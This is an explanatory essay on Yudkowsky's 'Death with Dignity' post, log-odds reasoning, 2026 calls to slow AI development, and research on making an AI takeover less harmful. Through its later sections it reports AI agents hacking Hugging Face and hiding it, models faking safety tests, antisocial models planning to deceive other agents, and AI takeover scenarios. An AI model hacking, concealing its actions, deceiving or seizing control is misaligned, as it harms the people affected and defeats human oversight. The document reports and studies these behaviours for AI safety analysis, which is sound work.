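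Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project has dignity only if it makes survival more likely. The phrase "dying with dignity" sounds like a proposal for a good ending, which is nearly the opposite of what he meant. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) searched the web for the phrase and found pages about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight ("Don't be ridiculous"), since that would not raise the log-odds. His measure does not include F, the value of failure, so reducing suffering or leaving a good successor earns no credit.

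The new name was meant to help with motivation. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chances of survival were so poor that doubling them would take them "from 0% to 0%", rounded to the nearest whole number, and few people can keep working for that. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains his solution as a change of goal. People in this position could try to change their psychology, but that is hard. They could persuade themselves that survival is likely, but a false belief affects their other beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Yudkowsky still believes survival is unlikely, but he replaces the all-or-nothing goal of surviving with the goal of raising the log-odds of survival a little, which anyone can try to do.

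### Which parts were a joke

A clarification that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares endorsed identifies two jokes in the post. One is the title, since neither a low estimate of survival nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. The other is the last answer, where Yudkowsky half pretends that the rest was an April Fool's joke. Everything else states his views honestly, though he uses "0%" loosely to mean a very small number.

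MIRI was still trying to reduce the risk, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Its staff also did not all share Yudkowsky's estimate. In a survey about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The odds implied by the highest and lowest estimates were almost five doublings apart. Soares's view had changed over the years. In 2014, a newspaper reported that he saw only a 5% chance of adequate safeguards. His estimate of humanity's chances later rose to double digits, after a conference at which people seemed ready to cooperate, and then fell again.

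### The arithmetic of log-odds

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, wherever it starts. The gain in probability varies a great deal:

| Odds before | Odds after | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1,000 | 2:1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1:19 | 2:19 | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 1:1 | 2:1 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 19:1 | 38:1 | 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

Ten doublings turn odds of 1:1,000 into 1,024:1,000, which is slightly better than even. The first five raise the probability by only 3 percentage points in total, and the last five raise it by more than 47.

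A little calculus gives the general rule. Let L be the natural logarithm of the odds, so that p/(1 − p) = e^L and p = e^L/(1 + e^L). Then

dp/dL = e^L/(1 + e^L)² = p(1 − p).

This is the slope of the S-shaped curve that relates probability to log-odds, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. It is steepest at p = 0.5, where the slope is 0.25. At p = 0.001 the slope is about 0.001, so a small gain in log-odds there adds only about 1/250 as much probability. (One bit is about 0.69 on the L scale, so small improvements gain roughly 0.69·p(1 − p) per bit.)

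Log-odds suit contributions that multiply. If survival requires three independent things to go right, each with a 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.1%. A team that doubles one of these chances adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but if three teams each double a different one, the overall chance rises to 0.8%. In the series of ten doublings of the odds, each doubling matters equally given the others, because removing any one lowers the final chance from 50.6% to 33.9%. Counting in percentage points would give the most credit to whoever came last.

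Log-odds are less suitable for measuring contributions that add to the probability of survival. If two projects each open a separate route to survival with a 0.1% chance of working, the first might raise the total from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is a gain of one bit. The second would then raise it from 0.2% to 0.3%, a gain of only about 0.6 bits, though both projects added the same amount.

Log-odds can be a badly misleading measure of expected value. With S at 100 and F at 0, one bit is worth 0.1 to someone who starts at 1:1,000 and 16.7 to someone who starts at even odds. Anyone deciding between survival work and some other use of the same year needs those figures, which a count of bits doesn't show. Yudkowsky's account of his own effort reflects this difference. He worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed to have something like a 50% chance. By 2022 he was taking some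 time off and trying a little less hard, reasoning that effort matters more where the curve of survival probability against log-odds is steeper.

Maximising average log-odds also leads to bad choices about gambles. A coin flip between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a fixed 0.5%. But its average log-odds are those of a 0.32% chance, so a person who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. They would even avoid information, because someone at 0.55% who is about to learn whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1% can expect to lose 0.8 bits by finding out, although nothing in the world has changed.

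Yudkowsky replied to this criticism that absolute probability is what counts in the long run, and that log-odds are for choosing the next step. A gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all your money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy has a positive expected return, but someone who expects many more chances to bet does better to refuse it and stake only a fraction of their money each time. Similarly, he thinks people should pursue small proportional increases in the odds as long as they expect more such opportunities, no single project offers a large jump in probability, and the odds are still very low. This is a reasonable defence of log-odds as a rule of thumb, but it leaves open whether the whole effort is worth making.

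### Three rules for people who expect to lose

Much of the post is about how not to behave. Yudkowsky's first rule is not to base plans on a comfortable but improbable assumption. For example, someone whose scheme will work only if alignment turns out to be easy may argue that humanity is doomed otherwise, so they should act as if alignment were easy. Yudkowsky objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too. After five assumptions with a 20% chance each, they are planning for a world that has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being the real one.

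He also thinks that untested schemes in this field are much less likely to work than they seem. One that seems 40% likely to work has practically no chance, he says, and even one that seemed certain to him might have about a 50% chance. Such schemes also take people and money from work that makes sense in the world as it appears to be. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people faced the bad odds and kept preparing, so that they had the resources to take advantage when their picture of the problem proved wrong in some helpful way.

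The second rule is not to lie to keep people's spirits up. If good people lie whenever it seems useful, others can't trust them, and they can't trust one another. An unexpected chance to survive might require many people to act together quickly, and someone who had spent years telling them that all was well would have trouble persuading them. Yudkowsky also advises against running through the streets wailing, since that makes true beliefs look foolish. But he would rather speak plainly and risk some panic than keep quiet. He had tried for a while not to alarm people, and it hadn't worked.

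The third rule is not to break ethical rules for schemes that will fail anyway. Yudkowsky writes that his own ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". His example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people see at once that this would damage trust, discredit the cause and probably end in arrest, while others count only the money that reaches the poor. He thinks the second group should rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong and not reason from consequences at all.

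This depends on the prediction that no extreme act would save the world, so it is not an absolute prohibition. Yudkowsky allows that there might be an argument to have if one would. But the first rule makes the prediction more believable, because a person desperate enough to consider such an act has probably already assumed away several reasons why it would fail.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish agrees that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he finds a slogan about dying demotivating. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player's "outs" are the unlikely draws that could still win the game. The player should work out what these are and play so that one of them would be enough, rather than try to limit the damage, because a narrow defeat is still a defeat. Ladish believes that this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better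 mindset. He warns against betting on one particular clever scheme, and says that people who know of no outs should start looking for some.

Card players can often work out their outs because they know what is in the deck. One reader, Joe Collman, objected that people working on AI risk cannot do this. They may be wrong that something is an out, and they may know only a small fraction of the outs that exist. If they decide that the only hope is to buy time, and forget to ask whether someone else might think of something better, some very destructive ways of buying time will look rational.

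This can go wrong. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival in every scenario, and a plan targets a scenario with a 2% probability. In that scenario, the plan raises the chance of survival to 20%. In all others it halves the chance, perhaps because it turns governments against everyone who works on AI safety. The overall chance then falls from 1% to 0.89%, but anyone who looked only at the target scenario would think the plan had made survival twenty times as likely.

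Ladish answered that finding outs is hard, but no harder than raising dignity, because in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody will have found an out and played to it. He knew of no outs himself and was working on things that outs might require. He also thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. Collman replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish called that a legitimate concern, but added that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

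Another reader pointed out that in many games the worst win is better than the best loss, which may not be true in life. A drastic step that does a lot of harm might be justified if it raised the chance of survival by two percentage points, but it would be much harder to justify if it added only 0.02 points. Someone following "play to your outs" would take the step in both cases if nothing better were available.

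As Yudkowsky and Ladish explain them, the two frames recommend the same work, which is to face the odds, look for openings, and avoid betting everything on one scheme. As slogans, they encourage different mistakes. "Outs" directs attention to particular ways of winning, which helps people who have found a real one and endangers those who only think they have. "Dignity" favours work that would help in many situations, much as a programmer who can't find a bug might tidy the whole program. It may also stop people from looking for a plan. Readers disagreed about which slogan motivated them more. The general preparation that Yudkowsky recommends seems the safer default for someone who knows of no outs, which was Ladish's position in 2022. Neither frame is a plan for a good ending. In a card game, every defeat counts the same, which amounts to treating F as fixed.

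### From the post to the book

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky expected little from politics. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later. But in 2023, in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, he called on governments to impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI systems. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He had heard that people outside the industry were reacting to the danger more sensibly than people inside it had for 20 years, which gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

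MIRI put more of its effort into policy and public communication. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the institute expects human extinction if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every field. But it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. In *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, the institute said it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

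One of MIRI's earlier experiments was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (*Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, 2025) that the book might put some people off, but that someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded. This applies the post's second rule. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, MIRI thought the public was tired of cautious messages and might rise up against AI if someone made the case without hedging.

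In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI and that everyone would die. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if somebody builds one, and it proposes an international treaty to make sure that nobody does. Governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, were no more hopeful than before about solving alignment in time, but a treaty looked to them more like a way to survive.

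Kraus argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The last matters most for the odds of a treaty. Kraus expects visible disruptions before then, such as job losses or AI-assisted terrorism, which could frighten governments into acting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks, but Kraus thinks it would take another book to assess that claim.

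Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If humanity faced the same risk, its odds of survival would be 1:199 and would have to double nearly eight times to become even. A reader who thinks each of Kraus's questions has an 80% chance of a bad answer, given bad answers to the earlier ones, would put the risk at 51%. One more bit, which doubles the odds of survival, would then raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points, compared with half a point at Yudkowsky's figure.

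In 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares were still trying to prevent the outcome they expected. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, marked the book's anniversary by giving away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%. This is a forecast about timing and doesn't imply that he gives survival nearly even odds. He also said, "I don't think it's inevitable". He referred to a C.S. Lewis essay in which the atomic bomb finds people playing tennis rather than cowering under desks. Soares would prefer it to find people lobbying their governments for treaties.

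### The 2026 calls to slow down

The post had advised people to prepare for a surprise that made survival easier. A possible example came in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A later version has 1,386 signatures and a comment from Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's best-known researchers, that the idea will work only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

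That same month about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. On the podcast Gioino reports on, Soares said the hack gave him hope because it had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, causing lasting harm.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI was making AI research drastically faster and a more capable swarm with similar goals to the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating between companies in democracies, and finally between governments worldwide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head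 of OpenAI, supported a voluntary slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay, Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that the call was gaining traction among the leaders of the largest companies.

In the post, Yudkowsky imagined researchers detecting signs that an AI was planning to deceive them, and their managers carrying on anyway because the evidence was uncertain and rivals were close behind. In 2026, the managers of rival companies instead responded to an incident that had done little economic damage by saying publicly that they should all go slower.

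But the main worry in the post was that someone else would go ahead, and the calls have not removed it. China called them a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). Amodei's September essay says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so treating it as a roll of the dice with fixed odds is a mistake. His company's first steps are modest. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to improve later models. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

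The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the danger to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible course is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from the dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Even the longer delay assumes that research stops during each wait, but companies could continue it with their older models.

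Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a slowdown of a year or two would not be enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations, but Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On Lifland's view, the calls improve the odds mainly by making an agreement easier to reach, and nobody has reached one yet.

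Opinion inside the companies may still be shifting. According to the 2022 post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. By November 2026, Christiano had joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he urged AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

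Among people who want a slowdown, the argument about outs has returned in a new form. Alexander (2026) recalls in *Against SURA* that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely and prepared for a world where the race continued and safety-minded companies used whatever lead they had to work on alignment at the last moment. A pause then came to seem more achievable. Alexander supports working for one but objects to people who would ruin the backup plan for a tiny improvement in the chance of a pause, for instance by insisting that careful companies stop regardless of what their rivals do. Irving (2026) answers in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can pause conditionally. It would stop research on making its models more capable, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This would preserve more of the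 backup plan, though any lead the company lost while waiting would be hard to recover.

People who prepare for a surprise may not recognise one when it comes. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gioino reports that Soares's warnings have reached a wider audience since then. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares had suggested that he consider staying to organise his coworkers. Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon ignored this advice.

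## Making an AI failure less bad

The calls for a slowdown are attempts to make survival more likely. A few researchers prepare for the case where all such attempts fail and a misaligned AI takes control. They try to raise F, the value of failure, and most worry chiefly about failures far worse than an empty universe. Gloor (2016) made the case for this work in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

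Gloor argues that a very good outcome requires the right people to build the first superintelligent AI, describe the values it should have, find a way to program them, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. If each step had an even chance of success and the chances were independent, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. The other outcomes differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Gloor thinks it may be easier to avoid the worst of them than to bring about one specific good future, and expects almost every moral view to approve of trying, or at least not to object.

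The comparison is plausible, but it assumes that people can tell in advance which AI systems would produce the worst outcomes, and that they can still influence a system they have failed to control.

### Near misses and other bad outcomes

Gloor sorts bad outcomes by how much control the builders had. In "controlled AI gone bad", the builders get the AI they wanted, but their goals are bad. They might not care about animals or simulated minds, or they might want to punish members of another religion. They might also give every living person a galaxy to rule with no restrictions, and some of those people would enjoy hurting others.

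In a "near miss", careful builders get almost everything right. For example, they might try to describe humanlike beings and the conditions in which they thrive, but make a programming mistake that specifies miserable conditions instead. The AI would then fill as much of the universe as it could with unhappy creatures.

An "uncontrolled AI" has goals that nobody intended, which probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. It might still cause suffering as a side effect. Its robot workers might be able to suffer, it might simulate the evolution of life in detail to learn what aliens are like, or it might go to war with other AI systems.

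A near miss can be worse than a complete failure because an AI whose goals mention feeling beings may create them in vast numbers, while one that wants only paperclips would create them only if they helped it make paperclips. Suppose success is worth 100, an uncontrolled AI 0 and a near miss −500. A project that turns uncontrolled failures into successes does more harm than good if it also creates more than one near miss for every five successes. Gloor therefore proposes reordering safety research so that people solve the problems behind the worst near misses first.

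Uncontrolled AIs may also differ in how much suffering they cause. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up some paperclips whenever it spends resources on a simulation. One that wants only to protect a single paperclip, or to keep its reward signal at the maximum, has almost all its resources left for research and defence, which could include running simulations. Gloor therefore suggests steering away from AIs with easily satisfied goals. The argument is speculative, since nobody knows whether the computations such an AI would run could suffer.

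### Backup goals and graceful fails

Some fail-safe measures direct ordinary safety research at the kinds of AI whose failures would be worst. Others, which Gloor calls "graceful fails", try to make the result of a failure more benign without making failure less likely. For example, an AI could have a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the backup would have to take over at the right moment. The backup would not help if a misaligned AI could pass the tests.

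Gloor expected builders who already worried about safety to accept such measures most readily. For other builders, he proposed "dummy goals" for early experiments. A dummy goal would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress with, and it would lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. The proposal suits systems whose goals a programmer writes down. Today's language models instead get their dispositions from training on text and then on feedback, so more recent work on fail-safe measures examines which dispositions training produces.

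### Traits to prefer in an AI that has taken control

Lukas Finnveden sets out a programme of this kind in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), which he updated in 2025. Under "backup plans", he first asks what we would want a misaligned AI to be like if it seized power. He then asks how we might have influenced that, even though our methods were too weak to make it safe.

One way to make an AI failure less bad is to make the AI less likely to be spiteful. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. This includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group. A spiteful AI might create suffering deliberately. It would also have less reason to settle a conflict, because it would value its rival's losses. Suppose an AI and its rival would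 each lose 10 units in a war, and the AI values each unit its rival loses at half a unit. The AI's net loss would then be only 5 units.

Training could produce spite in several ways. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest against the others, an agent gains as much by harming a competitor as by doing well. An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing from it. A reputation for spite can also help an agent, because others give way to one that seems willing to accept harm to itself in a fight. Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for their own results rather than their rank, using fewer zero-sum games, and removing examples of spite from the training data.

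Finnveden also wants a misaligned AI to be ready to cooperate. AIs might escape control while humans can still fight back, and a deal could then leave both sides better off. He suggests that an AI with diminishing returns to resources, for which a second galaxy is worth less than the first, would deal with others more peacefully. But such an AI begins to resemble the easily satisfied kind that Gloor wanted to avoid, a difficulty Gloor recognized in noting that these AIs may be easier to compromise with. Reducing spite is a clearer target, because it is hard to see how making a misaligned AI more spiteful would improve the outcome.

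Finally, the AI might care somewhat about what humans themselves want. (Finnveden separately considers whether some AIs might deserve power for their own sake.) The main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is more basic. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, CLR says that if AIs turn out misaligned, it would rather they were indifferent to us than malicious. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR has since narrowed its experimental work to malevolent personas, the bundles of harmful traits that a language model can take on.

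### Whether an AI would spare us

An AI that cared only a little about humans could still treat them well if doing so took few of its resources. Finnveden points out that the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources an AI could reach. The AI could leave us a small utopia, with enough surveillance to stop us from competing with it, and use nearly everything else for its own ends. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable would also slow its expansion, by more like a month than a year.

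In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that having little to lose is not in itself a reason to be generous. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by letting sunlight through to the Earth. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion and won't give you $77, the same share of his fortune.

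The reply works against anyone who concludes that an AI would spare us only because doing so would require little of it. It is weaker against Finnveden, who is trying to give the AI a reason to spare us. An AI with even a slight preference for our survival might make so small a sacrifice. But it might also have other slight preferences about what to do with the Earth, and those could outweigh its preference for our survival. It might also kill people for reasons unrelated to what sparing them would require in the long run. In a war between AIs, a delay of a few days could decide who wins, and an AI that was still weak might kill people to secure its takeover. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

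Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches a similar view, that takeover would cause large numbers of deaths but probably not literal extinction. It adds that, on typical worldviews, whether the expected death toll is 25% or 90% shouldn't change people's actions much. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long-run total, since a small human reserve adds little to F. But the difference is more than 5 billion lives, which matters to someone who cares about people now alive.

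### Surrogate goals

Some of the worst outcomes might come from threats that one agent carries out against another. A surrogate goal is an extra, harmless goal meant to attract such threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob leaves some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has prepared for such a threat by making the agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. She can now threaten to burn her money instead, and the agent will be just as likely to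 give in.

Suppose that if Bob left the market, he would lose $500 and Alice would gain $300, while the adverts would cost him $1,000. Suppose also that the agent gives in 60% of the time, and that Alice carries out her threat when it refuses.

| Threat | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attack adverts | 0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $700 | 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140 |
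| Burning $100 | 0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $0 = $300 | $140 |

Bob may still lose the market, but he no longer risks the adverts. Alice does as well as before, so she has no reason to punish him for changing his agent, as she might if he had programmed it never to give in. But she also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the adverts, though that may backfire if Alice ignores the surrogate goal and threatens him with the adverts.

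The details of surrogate goals are difficult to get right. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Such spheres practically never occur, so the goal rarely interferes with anything else. But a threatener who wants to raise the stakes might threaten both to make the sphere and to kill her. Baumann suggests that she treat larger spheres as worse, so that the threatener would threaten to make a bigger sphere instead. The threatener also has to believe that she really cares about spheres, and the sphere must be about as easy to threaten as her life. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

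Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that the arrangement is unstable. Once an agent cares about spheres, it has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. Alternatively, an agent that chooses the best overall policy in advance and sticks to it could treat threats against spheres as serious without changing its goals.

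Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave as the idea requires. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas. The models could only give in or refuse. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

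Just telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat, then answered the new version in a fresh conversation, with no sign that anything had changed. Training GPT-3.5 further on examples worked about equally well. The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. In these situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and further training changed them by about 9 points.

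The models tested were much weaker than today's, and the experiment didn't include a threatener choosing between the threats. The three-step method also depends on software around the model, which an AI that had escaped human control could stop using. Surrogate goals are therefore most promising for an AI that people still control and that faces a hostile AI. They offer little if a single AI with no concern for human values already controls everything.

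CLR now works on a more general idea called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might commit early to strategies that rule out such changes.

### Experiments on trust, spite and cooperation

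Whether training can shape the traits on Finnveden's list is partly an empirical question. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, each on about 12,000 invented documents describing how people use AI assistants. The document sets covered the same tasks and settings, but most users in the prosocial set wanted to help others, while most in the antisocial set wanted to exploit them.

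In one test, five AI agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons, the fishery could last indefinitely. Groups of the original model kept the fishery going for the full 12 months in all five runs. When one member was an antisocial model, none of 15 groups lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. In every one of those runs, the antisocial agent privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. With a prosocial member instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

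Groups of only prosocial models did worse than the original, lasting the year in only 6 of 15 runs, perhaps partly because the trained models sometimes failed to answer in the required format. Still, the experiment gives much stronger evidence that training can damage cooperation than that it can improve it.

In another test, a model could send some of $10 to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return part of it. Antisocial models sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting earlier partners. The models sent an average of $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, although the other player still kept the rest. A generally spiteful agent would have sent little in both cases, so the models' behaviour looks more like distrust or a wish to punish bad conduct.

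Even when the antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, the share of answers endorsing their view of users rose from 13.3% to 64.4%. The effect on how much money the models sent was less regular. A second model, OLMo, showed most of the same patterns but differed in some of the trust games.

Two other experiments come closer to measuring spite. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to a common pool and can then pay to punish one another. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players that had contributed more. This is what we would expect from spite, but retaliation can produce the same pattern, and the experimenters had to convert the models' free-text answers into numbers.

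In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) instead strengthened internal features of Llama-3.3-70B associated with manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In new situations, the model became more exploitative and callous by more than ten standard deviations, but its ability to recognise people's feelings remained intact. A model can therefore understand what hurts people and still be willing to hurt them, so teaching it more about human feelings would not necessarily make it kinder.

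Ordinary training can also remove cooperation that a model already has. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in games where selfish play leaves both players worse off. In one game, two players divide ten coins. A private round of rock-paper-scissors makes each coin worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players exchange messages before making their claims. If they take turns being the player who values the coins more, and that player always takes them all, each averages 50. If both claim everything, they split the coins and average 27.5.

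Models from several families learned to claim everything when trained for their own reward. Training for the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperative models that averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against greedy ones, which took 50.6. Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how each player's choices affect the other's learning. Its models averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy opponents, so they cooperated without letting others take much advantage of them. But 2 of 8 training runs still produced greedy models, and the method failed in all three runs with a different model.

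Finnveden would like an AI to cooperate even when nobody can force it to. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and changed unpredictably between versions. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible, then all defected. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when they had nothing left to gain from it. An AI that had taken control would not face human punishment, so last-round rates are a better guide to its behavior than overall rates, though the last round of a game differs greatly from control of the world. All these experiments show that training affects traits in systems that people still control, but they cannot show how those traits would develop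 in a system able to resist correction or change itself.

### Shaping an AI that nobody can align

Finnveden argues that some properties may be much easier to produce than others, which would answer the objection that anyone able to give an AI these traits could simply align it. For example, an AI that reliably accepts correction might be very unnatural, while one without spite might be fairly common. Developers could train several models in different ways, test each for the traits they want, and use the best one. Finnveden considers this a desperate measure because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake the results.

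Backup plans therefore depend on a middle case, in which people have too little control to align an AI but enough to influence it. Macé and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. An AI's early motivations might harden into its final goals, and people would then have to predict which motivations training creates and what they turn into. Or its goals might depend mainly on what training rewards. Rewarding spite less would then help, provided the AI adopted the rewarded goals and didn't just pretend to. The researchers aren't confident that either will happen.

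The value of this work depends heavily on how often the middle case occurs. Suppose 5% of failures involve a spiteful AI and are worth −200, and the rest are worth 0, so that F is −10. A project that halves the chance of spite raises F to −5 if it works in every failure, but only to −9 if it works in a fifth of them.

The traits also have to last. Macé and colleagues think preferences may outlast other features, because an agent usually tries to protect its goals. The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the gains from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to return to dispositions from pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from text. That favours changing the early training data over correcting the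 model at the end. But Piche and colleagues found that selfish rewards soon eroded their models' initial cooperation. CLR researchers concede in *a case for model persona research* that enough optimisation might produce the same traits in every AI, whatever its early character.

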